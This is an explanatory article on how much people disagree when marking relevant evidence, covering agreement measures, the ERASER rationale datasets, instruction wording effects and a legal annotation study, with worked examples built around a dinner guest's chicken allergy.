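# Human disagreement about relevance and how much agreement an AI system would need

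## What a relevance judgement is and how agreement is measured

A relevance judgement is a decision, by a person or a computer system, that some item matters to a given question or purpose. The item may be a word in a film review, a document in an archive, a line in a patient's notes or a moral consideration such as a promise. Researchers collect these judgements in large numbers. To test a search engine, they ask people which documents in a collection answer a query. To train or test a language-processing system, they ask people to highlight the words that support an answer. These people are called annotators, or assessors in document search, and two of them often mark different things in the same material.

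Disagreement about relevance matters for artificial intelligence because a system that advises or acts has to select the relevant facts from everything it knows or could look up. It may reason well about the facts it selects and still choose a harmful action because it ignored another. Developers might therefore want an AI system to share human judgements of relevance, but people differ, so someone has to decide whose judgements it should share and how closely. The information scientist Saracevic (2007) listed "How much relevance is enough?" among the questions that his field's general understanding of the term did not settle. There appears to be no accepted safety threshold for agreement about relevance. Anyone setting one has to draw on work in annotation, document search, moral reasoning and safety engineering.

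### Relevance as a relation

Researchers who study search treat relevance as a relation, whereas everyday speech treats it as a property of a fact. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) defines it as a relation between a text and an information need, meaning whatever led a person to search, and concludes that "all relevance judgments are opinions". Saracevic found that almost every definition in information science described relevance as a degree of fit between a document or fact and a request, as determined by a particular judge.

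*Relevance Theory*, by the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2004), gives the example of Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She phones her dinner host to ask what he will serve. He could truthfully answer "meat" or "chicken". Both answers bear on her question, but the second is more relevant to her because she learns everything she would from the first, and also that the meal could make her ill. So the relevance relation has at least four parts: an item (the chicken), a question (what is for dinner?), a purpose (staying well) and what the person already knows (her allergy).

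If any of these changes, the judgement can change too. A guest who asks the same question to choose a wine may care more about the sauce. If Mary rings only to ask when she should arrive, the menu is irrelevant to her question, though still relevant to her purpose. A host who doesn't know about the allergy has no reason to mention that the vegetable soup contains chicken stock. He and Mary would mark different lines of the menu as mattering for her dinner, even though neither had misread anything.

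Wilson and Sperber offer a general account of such cases. An input is relevant to a person when it combines with what the person already believes to yield a worthwhile conclusion, such as an answer to a question or the correction of a mistake. It is more relevant the more such conclusions it yields and the less mental effort it takes. The host could also have said, "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46". That is logically equivalent to saying that he is serving chicken, but it is less relevant to Mary because she has to do the arithmetic first. Saracevic objected that the theory rested on invented conversations and that nobody had tested it by experiment. The objection applies to the theory as a psychology of communication, but not to the more modest point that relevance depends on the person and comes in degrees.

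Relevance comes in degrees, but annotation tasks usually require a yes or a no, which makes agreement harder to measure. Two people could rank every item in the same order of relevance and still give different labels because they set different cutoffs. They may also have different kinds of relevance in mind. Lin and colleagues distinguish topical relevance (the text is on the subject), cognitive relevance (the reader can understand it) and situational relevance (it helps with the problem at hand). For example, a parent choosing between a public and a private school may find an article that is on the subject but doesn't help with the choice.

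### The frame problem and current AI systems

AI researchers met the difficulty of relevance early, as the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term in 1969 for a problem in logic. A program that has rules for what an action changes also needs rules for what it leaves alone, such as the colour of a box that somebody moves. With M actions and N properties, a programmer may have to write almost M × N of these extra rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version as more or less solved. Philosophers still argue over a wider version, which asks how any thinking thing can act on what is relevant without first checking everything that isn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and pulls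 out the wagon that holds the battery. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't realise that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plan one by one, and has just established that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, can label consequences as irrelevant, and sits outside the room labelling thousands of them until the bomb goes off.

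R1 is the most relevant of the robots for safety, because it found the room and the key and made a workable plan, but failed because it neglected one fact. Language models can pick out relevant facts in simple cases. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models a list of ten facts about a city, including an old café, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The models had to say which facts should affect a visitor's route to the library, and several commercial models scored consistently high. But the prompt listed all ten facts and explicitly asked which of them mattered, whereas the wider frame problem is hard because nobody has listed the facts in advance.

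*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which AI systems had to work out from the documents that make up Bram Stoker's *Dracula* how many people the count killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. One document is a newspaper report of an unidentified corpse lashed to a ship's helm. On its own, the report has no clear bearing on the question. But the captain's log, in another document, ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel, so a reader who has seen the log knows who the dead man is and can recognise the report as evidence. All nine existing systems that the team tried failed on the deaths aboard the ship. One had dropped the deaths from its memory before it reached the passages that point to Dracula. The team's own system, which rereads every document in the light of summaries of the others, found all 13 victims.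 This is a single question, and the team had an interest in its own system doing well, but that system also beat the best of the nine by 20 and 8.4 percentage points on two sets of questions about large document collections. Human annotators can disagree for the same reason that the question was hard for AI systems. Someone who reads the newspaper report first may leave it unmarked, while someone who reads it last may mark every word.

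### Enough evidence, all the evidence, and the evidence a model used

In language processing research, a rationale is the part of an input that someone marks as evidence for an answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with human rationales and drew two distinctions that affect any comparison between people and machines.

Agreement depends partly on how much annotators are asked to mark. A rationale is sufficient if it justifies the answer, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence for the answer. In a film review with six scathing sentences, any one of them may be enough to show that the reviewer hated the film. Two annotators who each mark a different one have zero overlap, even though they agree about the review and would probably accept each other's choice. Low overlap can therefore come from the instructions rather than a difference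 of opinion. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by collecting comprehensive rationales for some of the datasets that lacked them. The difference matters for safety in the case of Mary's menu. The words "roast chicken" are enough to establish that the dinner contains something she must not eat, but she also needs to know about the soup.

The other distinction is between plausible and faithful evidence. A model's rationale is plausible if people find it agreeable, which researchers usually check by comparing it with human marks. It is faithful if the model relied on those words to reach its output. DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting words and watching the model's confidence. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer on the full text x, and r is the rationale, then

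- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a review is negative. Its confidence falls to 30 per cent when the researcher removes the rationale, and stands at 85 per cent when the model sees the rationale and nothing else. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05, a good result on both, because a faithful rationale should have a high first score and a low second one. (Here the two words describe a model's reliance on a rationale, and not how thoroughly a person marked the text.)

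One explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the words in film reviews by their importance to a model. One used attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each word contributes at a certain step of the computation. The other used LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and observes how the output changes. The attention weights matched the human marks better, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale that runs to 1, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, at 0.187 against 0.129. The models date from 2019, and the team called the measurement of faithfulness an open question, but plausibility and faithfulness differ in principle. For example, an AI system could name Mary's allergy when someone asks what matters for the dinner, and then plan the dinner without taking it into account.

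### The measures, with one worked example

Inter-annotator agreement is how far different annotators give the same labels or marks to the same material. Most of the common measures start from a simple count. Suppose Ann and Ben each mark the relevant words in a 100-word text. Each marks 20 words, and 10 of those are the same. Every word then falls into one of four groups:

- a = 10 words that both marked
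- b = 10 words that only Ann marked
- c = 10 words that only Ben marked
- d = 70 words that neither marked

With N = 100 for the total, the formulas give:

- raw agreement = (a + d) / N = 80 / 100 = 0.80
- precision = a / (a + c) = 10 / 20 = 0.50
- recall = a / (a + b) = 10 / 20 = 0.50
- token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50
- intersection over union = a / (a + b + c) = 10 / 30 = 0.33
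- Cohen's kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Precision and recall compare one set of marks with a reference, which here is Ann's. Precision is the share of Ben's marks that Ann also made, and recall is the share of Ann's marks that Ben also made. When researchers compare a model with a person, the person is the natural reference. Between two people the choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't change F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because swapping Ann and Ben only swaps those two values. The same calculations work for other kinds of marking. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* applies F1 and kappa to ten pairs of experts who marked short bursts of brain activity in the same recordings.

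*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines pₒ in the kappa formula as the raw agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected if the annotators worked independently, each marking at their own overall rate. Ann and Ben each mark a fifth of the words. By chance, they would both mark a given word with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both skip it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they would be expected to agree on 68 out of 100 words. They agreed on 80, which is 12 more than chance, and the most they could have exceeded chance by is 32, so kappa is 12 / 32 = 0.375.

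Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among annotators to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *MentalMARBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting mental health disorders in Arabic text, describes alpha as a general coefficient that works for any number of annotators and for several kinds of scale. With ratings from 1 to 5, for instance, a researcher can count a one-point gap as a smaller disagreement than a four-point gap. For Ann and Ben, alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as kappa.

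A reader who saw only the 0.80 would think Ann and Ben largely agree, and one who saw only the 0.33 would think they largely disagree, but both figures describe the same 40 marks. The figures differ mainly in how they treat the 70 words that neither person marked. Raw agreement counts them all as agreements, F1 and intersection over union leave them out, and kappa includes them but corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement and kappa can therefore change a good deal with the length of the text, even if Ann and Ben make exactly the same marks.

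| Length of text | Raw agreement | Token F1 | Intersection over union | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 100 words | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 words | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

In the 40-word text, each annotator marks half the words. Two people marking half at random would share ten words on average, so a kappa of zero is fair. In the 1,000-word text, a developer could truthfully report 98 per cent agreement between two annotators who share only half their marks. Relevant items are usually a small part of a long text, which is when raw agreement most overstates how well annotators agree on what is relevant.

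Kappa can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, reviewers checked health websites against a code of conduct. On one criterion they agreed in 79.63 per cent of cases, but Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was −0.113, which is worse than chance. The paper attributes this to the uneven split of answers and concludes that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion. If reviewers each answered yes 90 per cent of the time, they would agree on 82 per cent of cases by chance, so 79.63 per cent would be below chance. The measures are closer when the labels are more balanced, but they still differ. *Pothen* (2026), which tests whether AI models can tell where cultural objects come from, reports 89.46 per cent agreement, an F1 of 88.19 per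 cent and a kappa of 0.787 for the same set of paired labels.

Measured agreement also depends on the scoring rule. DeYoung and colleagues also compare whole passages, and count a model's passage as a match only if its intersection over union with a human one exceeds 0.5. If Ann and Ben had each marked a single passage of 20 words, with 10 words in common, their score would be 10/30, or about 0.33, and this rule would give them no credit.

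Different kinds of disagreement can also produce similar scores. If Ann marks only 10 of the 100 words, and Ben marks those 10 and another 20, raw agreement is still 0.80, F1 still 0.50 and intersection over union still 0.33, while kappa rises slightly to 0.41. But now Ben has marked every word Ann marked and added more, as he might if he wanted all the evidence and Ann wanted only enough of it. Precision and recall are worth reporting alongside F1 because they show this difference. With Ann as the reference, precision is 0.33 and recall is 1.00.

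### Why "substantial" agreement is not a safety standard

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the best-known scale for this in 1977. *Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithm for Classification of Unintended Pregnancy* gives its levels as no agreement below 0, slight agreement up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Ann and Ben's kappa of 0.375 is therefore "fair". DeYoung and colleagues use the scale's vocabulary when they describe the human agreement in their datasets as "substantial or better".

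Other writers use different cut-offs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes kappa values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong. *Antibody Response against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a review of vaccine research, follows a scale by McHugh on which values above 0.80 are also strong and deserve high confidence. Lin and colleagues mention that language-processing researchers sometimes use 0.9 as a reference point for good agreement. A kappa of 0.85 can therefore count as almost perfect, strong, or slightly short of good, depending on the field. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, notes that researchers interpret Krippendorff's alpha on a similar scale and that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. It reports criticism that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and a proposal to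 judge agreement by replication instead.

Even a scale that everyone accepted would be unsuitable for judging safety, because it measures how consistent the labels are and ignores the harm a disagreement could cause. In the menu example, say the menu has 100 words and Mary marks 20 of them as relevant to what she can eat. An AI system marks 19 of the same 20 and no others, missing "chicken" in the line about the soup. Token F1 and kappa are both 0.97, near the top of the "almost perfect" band, but Mary eats the soup despite her allergy. The scores would be the same if the system had missed "with" instead. Averaging over a thousand menus does not help, because every marked word still counts equally. A measure of coverage, the share of a specified set of considerations that a system takes into account, would reflect the difference if the set included the allergy.

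## Agreement on highlighted evidence in the ERASER datasets

DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement in six of the ERASER benchmark's seven datasets, with kappas from 0.618 to 0.854. These figures seem to contradict what researchers often say, that people agree poorly about which words support an answer. The strength of this evidence depends on what people marked and whose marks the team compared.

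### What people marked

The questions are quite different across the datasets, and the average highlighted span ranges from about two words in e-SNLI to more than a hundred in BoolQ.

| Dataset | Question | What people marked | Who marked it | All the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not significantly change an outcome in a clinical trial? | Passages in the full article | Medical experts | For part of the test set |
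| BoolQ | What is the answer to this yes/no question? | Passages in a Wikipedia article | Crowd workers (comprehensive marks) | For part of the test set |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Words and phrases | One of the dataset's creators; two hired English speakers for the test set | For the test set |
| FEVER | Does Wikipedia support or refute this claim? | Sentences | Trained annotators | Disputed |
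| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a text correct? | Sentences | Crowd workers | More or less |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right? | Words in the question | Crowd workers | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Words in the two sentences | Crowd workers | More or less, but disputed |

People mark much more text when asked for all the evidence. In Movie Reviews, the original annotator marked 7.45 per cent of the text in a sample of 150 reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for everything, the share in a sample of 50 was 19.10 per cent. In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.38 to 4.47 per cent. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much instructions alone can reduce overlap. Suppose two annotators of the film reviews agree about what counts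 as evidence, but only the second is asked to mark all of it, so the second marks every word the first marks and more. Precision is then 1, recall is 7.45 / 19.10 = 0.39, and F1 is only 0.56.

It is unclear whether FEVER's rationales are comprehensive. One version of the ERASER paper lists it as the only dataset whose rationales are not. But Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, report that DeYoung's team counted it as comprehensive and that another team expected the opposite. The evidence suggests that it is not comprehensive. For 1 per cent of the data, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had expert "super-annotators" search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The experts' lists included 95.42 per cent of the sentences that ordinary annotators had chosen, but the ordinary annotators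 had found only 72.36 per cent of the sentences on those lists. Most of the worst shortfalls came from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which a super-annotator added 34 sentences, mainly from lists of his films. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), volunteers later checked the evidence that competing computer systems had returned for some of the claims, and found 308 new sets of evidence for claims that annotators had already labelled as supported or refuted.

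Wiegreffe and Marasović also dispute the classification of e-SNLI. Its instructions required annotators to mark only one piece of evidence for a contradiction, and when the answer was "neither", they could mark words only in the second sentence.

Readers can't fully reconstruct how any of the seven sets of marks was made. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that DeYoung's team described the annotators it hired for three datasets but not the detailed instructions it gave them. For the other four, the original papers include the instructions but few details about the annotators. This matters because Chiang and Lee's experiments showed that changing the instructions can change the marks.

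### The agreement table

DeYoung and colleagues report the following averages. The figure after each kappa is the standard deviation across documents.

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 | Precision | Recall | Annotators per document | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| BoolQ | 0.618 ± 0.194 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 3 | 199 |
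| Movie Reviews | 0.712 ± 0.135 | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 2 | 96 |
| FEVER | 0.854 ± 0.196 | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.855 | 2 | 24 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 ± 0.268 | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 2 | 99 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 ± 0.308 | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 2 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 ± 0.162 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 3 | 9,807 |

All six kappas are at least "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, and FEVER's is "almost perfect". But none measures agreement directly between two annotators from the same pool. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the team compared each annotator with the majority vote on each word, which included the annotator's own vote. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing ones. Evidence Inference has no figures because only one medical professional marked each article. The team thought this appropriate given the annotators'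 expertise, but without a second set of marks, nobody can check whether the experts would have agreed.

Comparing people with a majority that includes them raises the score. Suppose a third annotator, Cara, joins Ann and Ben on their 100-word text. Each of the three marks 20 words and each pair has 10 in common, so every pair has an F1 of 0.50 and a kappa of 0.375. Say that 5 of the words are common to all three. Each pair then shares another 5 that the third person left out, so the words with at least two votes number 5 + 15 = 20. Ann marked 15 of them: the 5 that everyone marked, 5 that she shares only with Ben and 5 that she shares only with Cara. Her F1 against the majority is 0.75 and her kappa is 0.69, and the same goes for Ben and Cara. Their agreement has risen from "fair" to "substantial" without anyone changing a mark. (With other patterns of sharing, F1 against the majority would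 be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.80.)

The figures for BoolQ and e-SNLI therefore probably overstate how well one annotator agrees with another. Some e-SNLI items come with all three sets of marks, so a researcher could calculate agreement between annotators directly for those items.

The rows for FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E avoid this problem, but their annotators were the benchmark's own designers, who presumably had a clearer idea than most crowd workers of what a rationale should be. The FEVER figure also comes from only 24 documents. Based on the standard deviation, the average kappa is between about 0.78 and 0.93 after allowing for sampling error, so a larger sample would probably still show high agreement between these annotators. The size of the unit they mark may matter more. FEVER annotators choose whole sentences, and a marked stretch averages about 30 words. Two people who pick the same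 sentence agree on every word in it, whereas people highlighting single words in e-SNLI can differ over each one.

### How much the two film annotators overlapped

In the Movie Reviews row, recall is nearly perfect (0.989) but precision is much lower (0.693), probably because there were only two annotators. A majority of two is both of them, so the "majority" rationale would contain only the words that both had marked. Each annotator would have marked all of those words, so recall would be 1 for any review where the two had a word in common. The reported average recall is very close to 95/96, which would fit one of the 96 reviews having no words in common and a recall of zero.

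If this reading is right, the precision figure can be turned into a direct comparison between the two people. Let A and B be the sets of words they marked. Then

- precision of the first annotator = |A ∩ B| / |A|
- precision of the second annotator = |A ∩ B| / |B|

and the average of the two is 0.693. The F1 between the two people is the harmonic mean of the same two fractions. If both people marked the same number of words, the fractions are equal and F1 is also 0.693. Intersection over union follows from it:

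- intersection over union = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.693 / 1.307 = 0.53

So two people who had to mark all the evidence in the same reviews would have agreed on only about half of the words that either of them marked. The table's F1 of 0.799 makes agreement look higher. Direct overlap would be even lower if one person marked more than the other. If one marked twice as much, the same average precision would give an F1 of 0.62 and an intersection over union of 0.45.

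Another possible reading is that one vote out of two was enough for a word to enter the "majority" rationale, and that the team used the individual's marks as the reference. In that case, an average precision of 0.693 would imply an F1 of about 0.56 and an intersection over union of 0.39.

The released data can't settle the matter. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that DeYoung's team collected more than one annotation per item for Movie Reviews and BoolQ but released only one. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "movie_rationales"*, which documents a common copy of the Movie Reviews data, lists a single set of evidence for each review and has no field for the annotator. It is also unclear why the agreement table covers 96 reviews when the team hired two people to annotate all 200 in the test set. The 0.69 and 0.53 therefore rest on a plausible reading that the unreleased annotations could confirm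 or disprove.

The original study of these reviews, *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), also found partial overlap. Annotators were told to mark enough rationales to be convincing, but not to go out of their way to mark everything. Four people marked about 100 reviews, and their averages ranged from 5.02 to 11.36 rationales per review, so the most thorough annotator marked more than twice as many as the least thorough.

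Zaidan and colleagues leniently counted two rationales as overlapping if they shared at least one word. Even so, the share of one annotator's rationales that overlapped with another's ranged from 39.7 to 80.1 per cent. Both extremes come from comparing the most thorough annotator with the least thorough. The least thorough marked about five rationales per review, of which about four overlapped with the other's. The most thorough marked about eleven, of which four or five overlapped. Most of the gap between the two percentages comes from this difference in thoroughness. Few rationales were idiosyncratic, since between 75.5 and 91.4 per cent of each annotator's rationales overlapped with those of at least one other annotator.

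High overlap can also hide disagreement. Four times, one annotator marked a phrase as a reason to see the film and another marked part of the same phrase as a reason not to. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". In a word count, the shared words would count as agreement, although the two annotators drew opposite conclusions from them.

### How ERASER scores a model

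DeYoung and colleagues use several measures of overlap between a model's marks and a person's. One is token F1, and another is an F1 score for whole passages, where a match needs an intersection over union above 0.5. The third is for models that give every word an importance score. Researchers plot precision against recall as they lower the cut-off for "important", then take the area under the curve.

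These measures can rank models in opposite orders. On Movie Reviews, a 2016 design trained only on sentiment labels got a token F1 of 0.322 but a passage score of 0.012, while a model built from two copies of the language model BERT got 0.145 and 0.075. The first model could choose any words, but the second had to choose whole sentences. A random ordering of the words can do well on the third measure. On CoS-E, random scores reached 0.594, compared with 0.606 for attention weights and 0.544 for LIME, so a score of 0.6 on that dataset is close to what chance produces.

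A partial-match rule makes sense because one extra word stops two passages from being identical but rarely changes their meaning. The 0.5 rule, which the team borrowed from computer vision, allows such differences at the edges. Two passages of equal length must share more than two-thirds of their words, so two 20-word passages need at least 14 in common. If one passage contains the other, the longer must be less than twice the length of the shorter. The rule is stricter for short passages. If a person marks "dog" and the model marks "white dog", the score is exactly 0.5, which is not a match.

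None of this makes 0.5 a standard for adequate agreement, and DeYoung and colleagues call their metrics "reasonable starting measures". A match can leave out the word that matters most, as in the example of Mary's menu. Their agreement table also doesn't include a passage score for people. A model's 0.075 on Movie Reviews is obviously low, but nobody knows what a second person would have scored under the same rule.

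Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, criticise the passage and token scores for other reasons. They argue that fixed thresholds and yes-or-no marks discard degrees of importance, and that counting shared words misses passages that mean the same thing. They also object to majority-vote rationales, which erase disagreement between annotators who may each have a reasonable case. The passage rule made a large difference in their own results. Two models they trained on hate speech had similar token F1 scores, 0.504 and 0.552, but their passage scores were 0.141 and 0.498.

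### Agreement in other datasets

Few datasets report direct overlap between individuals in a form comparable with the Movie Reviews calculation. *MFTCXplain* (2025) does so for Portuguese comments, in which annotators marked the shortest stretches that conveyed a moral sentiment. F1 between annotators ranged from 0.626 to 0.700, and intersection over union from 0.551 to 0.632. The same annotators agreed well on which moral categories applied, with kappas above 0.6 for all eleven. Two people who separately mark phrases in opinionated text therefore seem likely to share somewhat more than half of the words that either marks. This agreement is not low, but it is well below what the ERASER kappas suggest.

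Agreement on the evidence isn't always worse than agreement on the answer. Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for two hate speech datasets. In HateXplain, where three annotators judged each English post, alpha was 0.49 for the rationales and 0.42 for the labels. In HateBRXplain, where two experts judged comments about Brazilian politicians, it was 0.62 for the rationales and 0.75 for the labels. HateXplain offered three labels and HateBRXplain two, which may account for part of the difference between the label figures. (*Learning to Explain* (2026) gives 0.46 for the HateXplain rationales, citing the original publication.)

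In fact-checking, disagreement about evidence seems to cause much of the disagreement about the answer. *FEVEROUS* (2021) extends FEVER to whole Wikipedia pages, including tables. Overall agreement on the verdict was slightly below FEVER's 0.68, but it was 0.92 for claims where annotators had chosen identical evidence. Those may also have been the easiest claims, so the gap doesn't prove that choosing the same evidence leads annotators to the same verdict. For 27 per cent of claims, one annotator had chosen everything another had and more. As with the film reviews, some of the apparent disagreement is about how much to include.

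The highest figures come from studies in which annotators did not have to work out the reasons for themselves. For *LiTEx* (2025), two people re-annotated 201 items from e-SNLI after seeing the answer and a written explanation of it. Their highlights had an intersection over union of 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights. So even when people see the same explanation, they can highlight different words for it. The e-SNLI row in ERASER implies a level similar to the agreement with the original highlights, since an F1 of 0.799 corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.67, although that row benefits from the majority vote.

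*Learning to Explain* reports an alpha of 0.84 for short film-review extracts and 0.64 for judgements of grammar, but its two annotators were checking rationales written by a language model. People may be more likely to accept proposed evidence than to choose the same evidence themselves. *LiTEx* is a recent check on one of the ERASER datasets, but no study appears to have repeated the whole agreement table with independent pairs of annotators.

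People can also highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example from *LiTEx*, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" and gave the same answer. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Of 1,002 items with at least three explanations each, 61.2 per cent had explanations of more than one type.

Researchers can also raise agreement by training their annotators. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, agreement on which words indicated hate started at 61 to 80 per cent. It rose after the team held more guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the data again. The sessions may have raised agreement by clearing up uncertainty the first instructions had left about what to mark, or by teaching people with different views to mark the text in the same way.

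## Disagreement caused by an unclear question

A question or instruction is underspecified when it leaves open what should count as relevant. Suppose Mary's host asks two people to mark "whatever matters to Mary" on the dinner menu. One marks the dishes that contain chicken, because she is allergic to it. The other marks every dish that contains meat, because she also dislikes most other meat. Both have followed the instruction, and the host could have prevented the disagreement by saying whether to include foods she dislikes.

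Disagreement can also come from ambiguity in the text. If the menu offers "soup and pie with chicken", the chicken may be in both dishes or only in the pie. Two people who are both looking for chicken could still disagree about the soup. A clearer question wouldn't help them, so the host would have to rewrite the menu.

Researchers can't tell the two causes apart from an agreement score alone, because either can produce a kappa of 0.3. They can separate the causes by keeping the text fixed and changing the question.

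### Seven ways to ask which words matter

Chiang and Lee's experiments on instructions used 100 short extracts from film reviews, taken from SST-2, and 100 common-sense questions from CoS-E, which is also part of ERASER. They chose only items with an obvious answer and told the annotators what it was, so neither ambiguity nor disagreement about the answer should have had much effect on the marks. They also tried to exclude careless workers by using only people who had done well in a trial for the experiment on wording. In an earlier round, which admitted anyone with an approval rate above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although the instructions said that the researchers would reject blank ones.

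Three people marked each item under each of seven instructions. Four of the instructions were vague, and two more added examples to one of the vague wordings. Under the seventh, annotators judged each word by whether removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

| Instruction | Share of text marked, SST-2 | Share of text marked, CoS-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
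| Words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Parts critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 36% |
| Parts that support the answer, with examples of brief marking | 36% | 33% |
| Parts that support the answer, with examples of whole phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Words whose removal would lower confidence | 21% | 20% |

On SST-2, annotators who used the removal test agreed with each other much more than those given other wordings, and they marked the least text. Examples of whole phrases led people to mark more, but neither set of examples raised agreement. The vague wordings had no consistent effect. Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" in the instructions about words shortened the marks on SST-2 and lengthened them on CoS-E.

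Some of the disagreement between people with different instructions must come from how much they marked, as with ERASER's film reviews. They probably also chose different words. If one person marked 36 words of a 100-word review and another marked 21 of the same 36, kappa would be 0.64, but Chiang and Lee found only "fair" agreement between the removal test and most other wordings.

Most of this pattern did not appear on CoS-E. The removal test again produced the shortest marks, but agreement was already quite high with the vague wordings. Chiang and Lee suggest two reasons: the questions are shorter than the film reviews, and people share common sense more than taste in films. Two datasets aren't enough to tell which reason is right. Still, the results suggest that a vague question reduces agreement less when people have little room to interpret the material differently.

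The wording also affected which computer method looked most human. Chiang and Lee trained a language model to classify the reviews and used five methods to score how important each word was to it. When annotators had marked words that "support" the answer, a method called Gradient matched them better than one called Integrated Gradient, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.39. With the removal test, Integrated Gradient was ahead, at 0.47 to 0.42. The model and the reviews were the same in both comparisons. (These kappas are generous, since each is an average of the best match among three annotators.)

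### Two lawyers and 40 human-rights cases

Film reviews are low in stakes, and crowd workers annotated them. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) studied disagreement between two specialists in human-rights law. One had been a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a law professor who had trained there. For a dataset called RaVE, the two lawyers read the facts of 40 of the court's cases. In each case, applicants alleged violations of one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, giving 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the lawyers predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the facts that made this outcome more likely.

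Mean kappa was 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement was fair for 38 of the 76 pairs, slight for 22 and moderate for 13, while three had a kappa below zero. In another three pairs, one lawyer highlighted passages and the other found nothing relevant in the text.

The lawyers marked 485 and 373 words per pair on average, in cases that averaged 2,764 words. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 150 words that both marked out of roughly 700 that at least one marked, an intersection over union of just over 0.2. This estimate is rough, partly because the team ignored common words such as "the" when it calculated kappa, but it is less than half the 0.53 estimated earlier for the two people who marked film reviews for ERASER. The lawyers had helped to write the guidelines and had practised on ten other cases, so unfamiliarity with the task is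 unlikely to explain their low agreement.

Xu and colleagues sorted the possible causes of disagreement into two groups. The first has to do with the data:

- The text may be genuinely ambiguous. In law this often takes the form of uncertainty about the rules, because the drafters of the Convention used abstract language that judges can interpret in more than one way.
- The text may be badly written. Court officials summarise the facts, and some repeat themselves or include too much detail.
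- The annotators may lack context. This category includes underspecification, although the fault then lies in the task and not in the text.

The second group concerns the annotators. They may make slips or struggle with the software, their opinions or training may differ, and they or the law may change over time.

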